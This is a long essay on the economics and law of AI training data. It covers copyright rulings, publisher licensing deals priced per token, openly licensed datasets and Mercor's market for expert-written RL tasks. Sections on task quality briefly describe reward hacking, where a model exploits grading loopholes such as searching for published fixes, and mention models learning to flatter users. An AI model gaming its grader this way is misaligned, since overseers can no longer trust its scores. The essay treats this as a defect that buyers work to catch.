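The win in *Kadrey* gives developers limited reassurance, because the ruling decided the claims of only thirteen authors and future plaintiffs can learn from it what evidence to collect. Dilution is also likely to be easier to prove for some kinds of writing than for others. Chhabria doubted that machine-written novels would harm a famous author much, but thought they might crowd out lesser-known ones.

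### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on copying for AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, accused it of using Westlaw's headnotes, which briefly summarize the points of law in each opinion.

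In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains how the headnotes got into the system. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant" according to how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The system learned to match questions with answers from these examples.

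The memos were curated data, commissioned and carefully labelled, but they still led to a lawsuit. Paying for data doesn't remove the legal risk if the supplier copies someone else's work. According to the lower court's 2025 opinion (District of Delaware), the memo writers had been warned not to paste headnotes straight into the questions. On appeal, ROSS didn't dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase did.

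The Third Circuit ruled that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, since it only returned existing text. ROSS had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), a commentary on the opinion, describes the court's fair use analysis. ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only as training material and never showed them to customers. The court replied that both companies used them for the same final purpose, helping people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also had some ten million court opinions that it could have used for free, but it chose the headnotes because they saved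 work. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

That reasoning is about cost. ROSS had saved money on writing questions, but 2,243 headnotes contain less than half a million tokens, because Westlaw's editors aim to keep each one under 800 characters, or about 200 tokens. ROSS closed in 2021, five years before it lost the appeal, and blamed the expense of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). An estimate of expected liability should therefore include legal fees, which a developer has to pay even if it wins.

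### What the ruling means for chatbots

Rights holders read the decision broadly. Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, titled his article *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, which supports wide access to writing, called the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It also thinks the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect a text when there are only a few ways to express its idea. If short statements of law are protected, owners of other brief factual summaries have a better chance of suing too.

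Developers reply that a generative model turns its training text into something new, while ROSS's product did the same job as Westlaw. That defence is strong for a chatbot trained on a novel to help people write code, but weaker for one trained on news or reference articles that answers the questions people used to take to those sites. In Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. The decision binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so judges in California and New York, where many of the large cases are, can take a different view.

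Scraping could become more expensive everywhere if courts count lost licence fees for training data as market harm. The lower court in *ROSS* counted harm to the market for training data. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it said that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", even if the owner had never sold any. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit relied on the harm to Westlaw's existing market, where ROSS was building a substitute. If other courts accept lost licence fees as harm, each new deal, such as HarperCollins's licence for some of its books, will help to show that a market exists and make unlicensed copying riskier.

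### Europe and Japan

European Union law gives developers a clearer rule. Under a 2019 directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right. Owners of online material must make the reservation machine-readable. The rule therefore allows copying from an ordinary web page without a reservation, but not from a pirated library. The developer's main cost is detecting and respecting reservations. However, the exception may not cover everything that happens after the copying. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

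Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, its Copyright Act has allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial AI training, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the work. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner, for example when a developer copies a database that its owner sells for analysis.

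## Reddit, News Corp and the price of permission

A licence removes much of the legal risk of scraping, because the owner agrees in advance to the uses it covers. Rob Kelly, who used to run a magazine company's licensing business, has counted 99 such deals with AI companies, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Their prices are hard to compare with the cost of a crawl, because the contracts are usually secret and often cover much more than training.

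### The main deals

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected the reported terms of 24 data deals from 2020 to 2025. The table lists the main text licences among them, plus a later deal between News Corp and Meta. The terms of that later deal come from Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026).

| Seller | Buyer | Year | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | 2024 | about $60 million a year |
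| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | OpenAI | 2024 | at least $16 million a year |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | 2024 | $23 million |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 per book, half of it for the author |
| The New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| News Corp | Meta | 2026 | up to $50 million a year for three years |

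The headline price of a deal can overstate its cost to the buyer. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for using its models, and a credit costs OpenAI only the computing needed to honour it. If $50 million of the $250 million were credits that cost half their face value to serve, OpenAI's real cost would be $225 million. Credits also encourage News Corp to build products on OpenAI's models, which makes switching to a competitor harder.

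Most recent deals have no public price. Meta signed seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, and added Condé Nast in 2026. Apple has offered more than 20 news organisations partnerships for its Siri assistant, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI and Future (2026) announced that they had renewed their agreement, which brings articles from Future's specialist magazines to ChatGPT.

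Reddit has had more trouble getting a new deal. According to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), it was exploring one with Google in September 2025 but had announced nothing when it reported results on 30 July 2026, and its shares fell 21 percent the next day. Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (2026) reports that the revenue category that includes Reddit's data licences brought in $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35 percent from a year earlier but only about 5 percent of total revenue.

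### What the deals cost per million tokens

A price per token needs a token count, which none of these sellers publishes. For some of them, other figures allow an estimate.

The HarperCollins deal is the easiest to price per token because its fee is per book. At 93,000 tokens per book, the $5,000 fee comes to about $54,000 per million tokens. That is some 500 times the $107 it would cost to buy and scan second-hand books, and more than the $32,000 Anthropic agreed to pay for pirated ones. Microsoft signed the deal before Judge Alsup ruled that scanning and training on purchased books was fair use, so it couldn't count on the cheaper route. With statutory damages of up to $150,000 per book, a 3.3 percent chance of the maximum award would have justified the fee.

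For *The New York Times*, the law professor Matthew Sag offers a useful figure. He and his colleague Peter Yu calculated that the newspaper would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. That implies an output of:

15 trillion tokens ÷ 316,000 years = about 47 million tokens a year

If Amazon's $20–25 million a year covered only new articles, it would be paying $420,000 to $530,000 per million tokens. If the fee covered everything since the paper's founding in 1851, and the paper had always published as much as it does now, the archive would hold 8.3 billion tokens. Amazon would then be paying $2,400 to $3,000 per million tokens for each year of access.

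Reddit reported more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments in its 2024 stock-market filing. If they average 50 tokens each, they total about 850 billion tokens, and Google's fee comes to about $71 per million tokens per year. The 50-token average is a guess, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

The size of News Corp's archive is unknown, but the deal can't have been cheap per token. For $250 million to work out to $10 per million tokens, News Corp would have to supply 25 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3. Even if its newspapers had together published ten times as much text as *The New York Times* every year for a century, OpenAI would be paying about $5,300 per million tokens.

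| Text | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Reddit, whole archive | $71 a year |
| *New York Times*, whole archive | $2,400–3,000 a year |
| HarperCollins books | $54,000 |
| *New York Times*, new articles only | $420,000–530,000 |

*Based on the token counts estimated above. Training the 100-billion-parameter example model once costs $1.14 per million tokens.*

These prices are far above what ordinary text is worth for pretraining. The repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues implies that a developer on its fourth epoch should pay at most $0.21 for a million fresh tokens of the same quality, and one on its sixteenth epoch at most $1.86. For a large developer that uses the text in ten training runs a year, each for a model with 500 billion active parameters, the limits rise to about $10 and $93. Reddit's fee lies between these limits, so the text's value for training alone might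 just about justify it. The newspaper and book licences would be worth their price for training only if their text were tens to thousands of times more useful per token than a good web page, and no published experiment has found a difference close to that.

### What else the buyer gets

A chatbot can't answer a question about this morning's news from its training data, because the model finished training months ago. Instead, it searches for relevant pages, adds their text to the question and has the model write an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it requires permission to fetch and display current articles. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists the right to display content in response to users' questions first, ahead of a general right to "enhance its products".

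In November 2026 Anthropic made its first licensing deal with a news publisher, paying the Associated Press for live results on the night of the US midterm elections. This is an extreme case, because vote counts have almost no value for pretraining, but a chatbot without them is at a serious disadvantage on election night. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company had relied on fair use for years while competitors paid. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Adweek*, adds that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to force it to negotiate, and that Claude struggled with questions about recent events.

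Live access can justify a large fee because the developer spreads it over all its users. For a chatbot with 500 million users, $50 million a year is ten cents per user. Meta has a similar reason to pay for local news. As its assistant Muse reaches new countries, users ask about news and politics there, and Davies reports that Meta has so far responded by signing up publishers.

**Reliable delivery.** A licensed feed arrives as clean text with dates and authors attached, and it doesn't stop working when the publisher redesigns its site. That can explain only a small part of the fees. Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells the results, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, according to *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026). At 1,200 tokens per page, that is $0.83 per million tokens. Sites that try to block scrapers are more expensive to copy. By the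 earlier estimate for browsers and proxies, copying 850 billion tokens from Reddit would cost about $4.3 million, and the scraper would have to keep returning for new posts. Reddit planned a test, starting in late 2026, of a version that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI scraping, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). If that works, scraping Reddit will become more expensive, and Reddit can charge more for a licence.

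A licence can also protect an AI developer from lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha dropped its case against OpenAI when the two signed a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, has linked licensing and legal action more openly. In August 2026 he said the company was in advanced talks about further licences, and warned AI companies accused of taking its content that its legal campaign could also target their customers (Katz, 2026, *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*). A developer that sees a 25 percent chance of having to pay such an owner $1 billion should be willing to spend $250 million to avoid that risk, even if the articles add nothing to its models.

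Copyright explains less of Reddit's fee. Sag points out that Reddit's users own their posts and give the site only a non-exclusive licence, so Reddit can't sue over them for copyright infringement. But it can sue for breach of its terms of service, and it sued Anthropic on that ground in 2025.

**Training rights** now matter less than they did. The Media Copilot reports that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while Kelly now finds that training is the emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent. Many deals cover both training and answering users' searches. For example, Meta may use Newsmax's archive and current articles for both, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026).

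News licences are only weak evidence that developers now pay for curated data, which was the second step of the case against scraping. Much of the money pays for things that neither a crawl nor a curated training set provides, such as tonight's election results.

Some sellers want users as well as cash. Reddit's executives want chatbots to credit the site and send users to it, and Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets people request a quote from a plumber. A seller that expects new users can accept a lower fee, so the cash price of such a deal may understate what the text is worth to the buyer.

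### Selling the same text twice

Text is nonrival, meaning one buyer's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. News Corp can therefore sell the same articles to OpenAI for about $50 million a year and to Meta for up to $50 million more, at little extra cost. Kelly calls this kind of income "gravy" because the journalists have already written the articles for readers.

This separates the price from the cost of production. A publisher gains from any fee that exceeds the cost of the contract and the harm to its other sales, so it could accept a very low one. The fee it can charge depends on how much the buyer needs the text and what the alternatives are. For text already on the open web, a rational buyer will pay no more than the cost of scraping it plus the expected liability, even if the text is worth more. A court ruling in favour of fair use lowers that limit, and a successful lawsuit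 or a better method of blocking raises it.

A licensed archive improves a developer's model but gives it no lead over competitors that license the same archive. Exclusive rights would, so they should cost more. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's agreement with OpenAI as exclusive and suggest that this raised the price. But News Corp has since licensed its content to Meta, so any exclusivity must have been narrow or temporary.

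### Judging text before buying it

A buyer can't tell how useful a dataset is without examining it, but once it has a copy it has less reason to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. It can drive sellers of good data out of the market, because buyers who can't recognise it will offer only an average price.

The usual compromise is for the developer to train two small models, one with a sample of the data and one without it, and compare their scores. This works for a large dataset in a narrow subject, but less well for a news archive. *The New York Times*' estimated 8.3 billion tokens would make up less than 0.1 percent of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The effect of adding them could be smaller than the random variation between two training runs.

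The result also depends on what the developer already has. News agency stories appear on hundreds of sites, so an archive of them may contain little new to a model trained on a crawl. Developers may not need the seller's sample for older articles, since Common Crawl already holds millions of articles from subscription publications. That makes the text easier to judge but weakens the publisher's bargaining position.

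Buyers can't tell who owns the rights by inspecting the data, either. A magazine's archive may include work by freelancers who sold only the right to print it once. A careful buyer therefore asks for an indemnity, a promise that the seller will cover the cost if someone else sues.

### What it would cost to write the text again

These fees can also be compared with Kandpal and Raffel's replacement cost of about $1,600 per million tokens. At their assumed 30 words per minute and $3.85 per hour, the cost of 1,000 words is:

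1,000 words ÷ 30 words per minute = 33.3 minutes = 0.556 hours

0.556 hours × $3.85 = $2.14

A million tokens costs 750 times as much, which gives the $1,600. A 2,000-word blog post would cost $4, an academic paper $11 and a textbook $642.

The paper's abstract puts the cost of the 64 models' datasets at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, but its main text gives a ratio of 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The size of the dataset has surprisingly little to do with such ratios. If a developer trains on each token once, doubling the dataset doubles both costs and leaves the ratio unchanged:

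dataset cost ÷ training cost = $1,600 ÷ compute cost per million tokens

This gives a ratio of about 1,400 for the 100-billion-parameter example model, 14,000 for a model with 10 billion active parameters, and 280 for one with 500 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has a high ratio mainly because it was cheap to train. The ratio would rise again if chips became cheaper, even though the writers' work would be the same.

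Both assumptions are deliberately low. Someone who has to research, think and revise might manage 500 words an hour. Kandpal and Raffel also cite pay of $1 to $50 an hour for people who label data for AI companies.

| Speed | Hourly wage | Per 1,000 words | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words a minute | $3.85 | $2.14 | $1,600 |
| 500 words an hour | $3.85 | $7.70 | $5,800 |
| 30 words a minute | $50 | $27.78 | $20,800 |
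| 500 words an hour | $50 | $100 | $75,000 |

Kandpal and Raffel also raise their estimate by counting every word in a dataset equally, including repeated passages and advertising. Nobody commissioning a dataset would pay for spam, so an equally useful one could be shorter. Developers could also share the bill, because they can all use the same text and their datasets overlap. Ten trillion tokens at $1,600 per million would cost $16 billion, or $1.6 billion each for ten developers.

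Kandpal and Raffel compared dataset costs with the annual revenue of ten developers and concluded that few companies could afford to pay. They found that the datasets would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the developers and more than all of it at three. The largest developers have since grown so much that $16 billion is less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in two quarters. Labour is a harder limit than money. Even at typing speed, writing ten trillion tokens would take about 4.2 billion hours, a year's work for some two million people.

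Replacement cost also differs from market price. The estimated fee for Reddit's archive is $71 per million tokens per year, less than a twentieth of the cost of having people retype that much text at the lowest wage. HarperCollins charges more than 30 times that cost. Buyers care about what the text does for them and what else they could use, and neither depends on how long it took to write.

Replacement cost also does not measure what a writer loses. Someone who answered a forum question ten years ago loses no income when a developer copies the answer. A travel guide writer may lose far more than the original hours of work were worth if readers start asking a chatbot instead. Kandpal and Raffel's figure is best understood as a measure of the unpaid labour developers have used.

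### How far open licences go

At the other extreme, a developer can limit itself to text that anyone may copy and reuse. Researchers including Kandpal and Raffel released the largest careful test of this approach, the Common Pile, in June 2025. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents, old books and transcripts of openly licensed videos. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly two trillion tokens before filtering. The researchers excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use or changes, and tried to avoid pages where someone had attached an open licence to another person's work.

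They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar amounts of training on unlicensed text. The Comma models were relatively strong on academic knowledge and programming, and weaker on everyday common sense. That fits their training data, since open licences are common in science and software but rare for chat, hobbies and entertainment.

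So a developer that avoids unlicensed text entirely can match the models of 2023. Newer models of this size are far better, partly because developers train them on much more data. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, released in 2025, used 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run. The Common Pile's researchers also compared datasets in a smaller experiment under identical conditions. The Common Pile did better than earlier openly licensed collections and the Pile, an older dataset with unlicensed text, but worse overall than the filtered crawl FineWeb.

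Developers can gather more text if they count a site as permitting scraping unless it has refused. In September 2025 a group of Swiss universities released Apertus, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on 15 trillion tokens of public text and left out sites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including pages collected before the request. The models scored close to other leading models with fully public training data. Apertus shows that a developer can respect refusals at large scale, but it doesn't show that a developer can get everyone's consent, because most of the text has no open licence.

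The Common Pile still involves scraping. Part of it is openly licensed pages from Common Crawl, and the researchers downloaded much of the rest from public websites. Open licences remove most of the legal risk and the need to pay for the text, but someone still has to find, copy and clean it.

### Can licensing supply trillions of tokens?

Sag argues that licensing can't replace fair use as a source of training text for large models. A magazine company can sign one contract covering decades of articles, but few owners have that much text, and even the largest have only a tiny fraction of what a model needs. The rest belongs to millions of people whose pages each add almost nothing to a model. Negotiating with each of them would cost more than the pages are worth. Sag adds that text from large publishers lacks the variety of the web, so more of it wouldn't solve the problem.

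The size of the fees is less of an obstacle than it may seem, at least for the largest developers:

| Price per million tokens | Cost of 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| $1 | $10 million |
| $10 | $100 million |
| $71 (Reddit's estimated fee) | $710 million |
| $54,000 (HarperCollins) | $540 billion |

Anthropic could cover the cost in the third row with about a week's spending on compute and infrastructure. But the August 2026 Common Crawl came from 40.2 million hosts. If finding each host's owner and signing a contract took $100 of staff time, the contracts would cost about $4 billion before any licensing fees, or 40 times the price of the text itself at $10 per million tokens.

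The best case for licensing is therefore that developers don't need a separate contract with every owner. Platforms such as Reddit already collect the right to license their users' posts, and machine-readable terms such as RSL's could let a crawler accept a price automatically. Publishers are also organising. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 40 new members have joined a group that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. A developer could buy licences from the few owners who pose most of the legal risk, use open text where it exists, and pay a small automatic fee for the rest.

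*Models & Junk Food*, from the consultancy Outsell, goes further and declares that the scraping era is over, citing around 80 licensing deals, legal risk and new regulation. It argues that licensed data improves models as well as reducing risk, but offers no experiments to support this, and Outsell sells advice to companies that want to license their content. The prediction also looks too confident now. Pachal reports that large deals were slowing by October 2026, and that one publishing executive said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped.

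Automatic payment is also moving away from training. In July 2026, Cloudflare changed its system from charging for each crawl to paying publishers when an AI answer uses their pages. The marketing company AirOps analyzed more than 548,000 pages and found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its final answers, according to Pachal. Paying per answer appeals to developers because they pay only for useful pages. But it requires knowing which pages contributed to an answer, and nobody can reliably trace a model's general knowledge to particular pages in its training data.

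Sag uses this problem to explain why a collecting society, which works well for music, would struggle with training text. The American society ASCAP sells blanket licences and divides the money according to which songs people play. It pays nothing to members who have earned less than the minimum of $1 for a bank transfer or $100 for a cheque. Training text has no equivalent of a playlist, so a society would probably have to divide its income equally or by length. A blogger with 100 posts of 2,000 words has written about 267,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the blogger's share would be $2.67, before deducting the cost of finding and paying them.

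Licensing can probably cover the large publishers and platforms, and perhaps a good deal of specialist writing. If the law also required permission from the millions of small sites, developers would mostly drop those pages, unless automatic licensing became very cheap and nearly universal. Such a requirement would also favour the largest developers, since a startup can't spend $710 million on text.

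### Who gets the money

Few of the existing deals pay the people who wrote the text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that 7 of their 24 deals compensated the original creators, and write that the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries. But their table marks only nine of those 17 as paying creators nothing, and most of the other eight as partial, unclear or not applicable. The list also includes Salesforce's takeover of a software company and the free Common Crawl archive, where there was no licence fee to share. One of the seven deals that paid creators is Anthropic's settlement with authors, which compensated them for piracy.

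Whether creators get a share depends largely on their contracts. HarperCollins needed its authors' agreement, so they could claim half of the $5,000. Staff journalists usually get no share, because their employer pays them a salary and owns their articles. But *Le Monde*'s journalists receive a quarter of its AI licensing income because their unions negotiated for it. Reddit's users wrote the posts without pay and get nothing from the $60 million a year.

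## Mercor and the market for expert-made training tasks

AI developers get new training material from lawyers, bankers, programmers and other professionals, who, unlike Reddit's users, are paid for it. Much of this work comes through Mercor, a San Francisco company that had barely any revenue in 2023 and took in hundreds of millions of dollars in the first half of 2026. Its growth is good evidence that developers now pay for curated data, but whether it is also evidence against scraping depends on what they are buying.

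### What Mercor sells

Brendan Foody and two high school friends founded Mercor as a largely automated staffing agency for startups that wanted to hire programmers abroad. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 investigation by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field for *The Verge*, describes how Mercor moved into training data. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known supplier, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Foody decided to sell to AI developers directly.

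At that time, contractors mostly compared chatbot replies and marked the better one. This is a crude way to train a model, which may learn to flatter users instead of checking facts. Developers now also want tasks with rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. In one medical example from OpenAI, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for 19 things, such as telling the user to check for a pulse. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that one rubric can take ten hours or more.

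The most elaborate product is an RL environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk to startup founders, Foody divides it into three parts: a "world" of documents and messages from an invented company, copies of the apps people would use there, and tasks with a way to grade them. Some customers order custom tasks. Others buy ready-made sets, which Mercor sells to several customers, and a few hire the experts by the hour.

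Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to Foody's talk, about as much as 5,000 full-time workers. The company says its network has more than five million experts, so the average member worked about half an hour.

### One legal task, from commission to training

In Foody's example, lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins write a scenario based on a real project and outline the emails, contracts and other files that the case would produce. AI models help write the files, and Mercor loads them into a copy of Google Workspace.

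A lawyer then writes the task. In this example, the model has to compare the maximum liability of two invented companies, an oil tanker operator and an energy firm, under an oil pollution law. The answer depends on details scattered through the files. The lawyer also writes the rubric, which has to credit every valid approach but not answers that only look right. To test the rubric, Mercor has a model attempt the task about ten times, and reviewers check whether the scores match their own judgment.

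Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes what happens when a buyer trains on such tasks. The training software starts an isolated copy of the invented company's computer system, and the model opens files, runs calculations and submits an answer. It makes 16 attempts at each task. A grading program scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version of the method, the size of the adjustment depends on:

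score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

If 2 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.125. The successful attempts get a strong push of +0.875 and each failure gets a weak one of −0.125. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. For a model that passes with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a pass and a failure is:

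1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model's success rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 20% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

*Chance that a group of attempts teaches the model anything, for a task graded pass or fail.*

A good task is therefore one the model can already do occasionally. Mercor trained an open Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters on 1,928 tasks in law, banking and consulting. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks of the same kind rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent.

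### What tasks and environments cost

The best public data on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and startups that build training environments for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026.

| Product | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| Simple replica of a website | about $20,000 |
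| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

A replica can support hundreds of tasks. If each supports 300, the simple replica adds $67 to the cost of each task and the complex one adds $1,000. The premium for exclusive rights also makes sense, because a seller that could have sold the same tasks to four or five developers gives up the other sales.

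Foody gives a wider range, from $50 to $10,000 per task. Labour accounts for much of the price. Ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. That hourly rate is high even in this market. About 20 percent of contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earn more than $90 an hour, according to Labelbox figures cited by ForkLog.

Some leading developers buy as many as 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, according to Foody. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost $100 million a month. Two customers spending that much would have exceeded Mercor's revenue in June 2026, so the average price must be much lower.

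Tasks also lose their value faster than web pages do. A developer can reuse an encyclopaedia article for every new model, but a task that challenged last year's model may be too easy for this year's. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

### Why a bad task is expensive

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells tasks and environments, argue that developers should pay for quality because they will spend so much on training. Their estimate of the compute per task assumes that the model tries each task 64 times on five separate occasions, and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt:

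64 attempts × 5 occasions × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million tokens = $2,400

That makes 160 million tokens of attempts. A $1,000 task therefore adds $6.25 per million tokens to the $15 of compute, while a pass over a million tokens of scraped text costs $1.14 for the 100-billion-parameter example model. The model also gets less feedback for the money, because it receives a correction after every token in pretraining but may receive only one grade for a whole attempt in RL. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that the first version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem.

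The $2,400 figure is uncertain. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a guess of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, and a reader replied that this was 10 to 100 times too low. In Foody's example, training on 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of compute, or about $278 per task.

These differences determine whether quality is worth paying for. Suppose cheap tasks cost $200 each and half of them work, while carefully made tasks cost $2,000 each and 95 percent of them work. The cost per working task is the price of a task plus its compute cost, divided by the share of tasks that work.

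| Compute per task | Cheap tasks | Careful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $278 | $956 | $2,398 |
| $1,800 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $2,400 | $5,200 | $4,632 |
| $10,000 | $20,400 | $12,632 |

*Cost per working task. The prices are within the range that Barber and Denain report, but the failure rates are invented.*

So Erdil and colleagues' argument holds for a developer that spends more than about $1,800 on compute per task. A smaller developer might do better with cheap tasks, especially if it can spot the broken ones before training on them.

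Grading mistakes also raise compute costs. If a grader passes 10 percent of wrong answers and fails 20 percent of right ones, the average difference in score between right and wrong answers shrinks to 70 percent of what it should be. The model then needs roughly twice as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.7²) to learn as reliably. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes recent theoretical work which predicts that such errors slow learning without changing the final result, so enough compute should make up for them. That can only be true of random errors, because if the grader has a loophole, more training makes the model better at using it.

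### Quality failures and how buyers check for them

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important sign of quality was resistance to reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the grading. For example, a model that has to fix a bug might search for a published solution or look for the fix in later versions of the project. One researcher complained that many environments are useless because people use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites. Suppliers also struggle to stop contractors from using chatbots to do their work.

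Mercor found serious faults when it prepared its own tasks for training. A tool for reading PowerPoint files returned nothing even when it had worked, and another scrambled tables in PDF files. Fixing these and similar problems raised a smaller model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 percent before any training. On some other tasks, the model hardly learned until Mercor replaced the program that compared files before and after an attempt. A buyer that skipped these repairs would have used much of its compute teaching the model to work around broken software.

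To catch bad tasks early, buyers can ask a second expert to solve a task without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved. They can also require a minimum success rate from the model, often 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Mercor also recommends a trial run on a few dozen tasks, because a model that can't learn even those won't benefit from thousands.

Commercially, the most important measure of training tasks is how much they improve the model. Foody said Mercor bases some prices on what a higher leaderboard position is worth to the customer. At $2,000 per task, the 1,928 tasks in Mercor's experiment would cost $3.9 million, or about $345,000 for each percentage point gained on the 480 test tasks. At $200 per task, each point would cost $34,500. Because Mercor built both the training tasks and the test, a buyer would want to see a gain on its own work before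 paying either price.

### Mercor's revenue

The best figures for Mercor's revenue first appeared in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published in July 2026. The documents show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told investors that its biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

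Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays contractors. If we assume they receive two thirds of it, they earned about $410 million in those six months and Mercor kept about $205 million for everything else. Foody says the margin varies with how specialised a task is.

Most of the larger figures in the press are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Foody put annualised revenue above $2 billion in June, and the research firm Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion at the end of October. Mercor's actual revenue for 2026 will be lower than that.

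In November, investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the round totaled $750 million, including a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor hasn't disclosed how the money was split between employees and the company.

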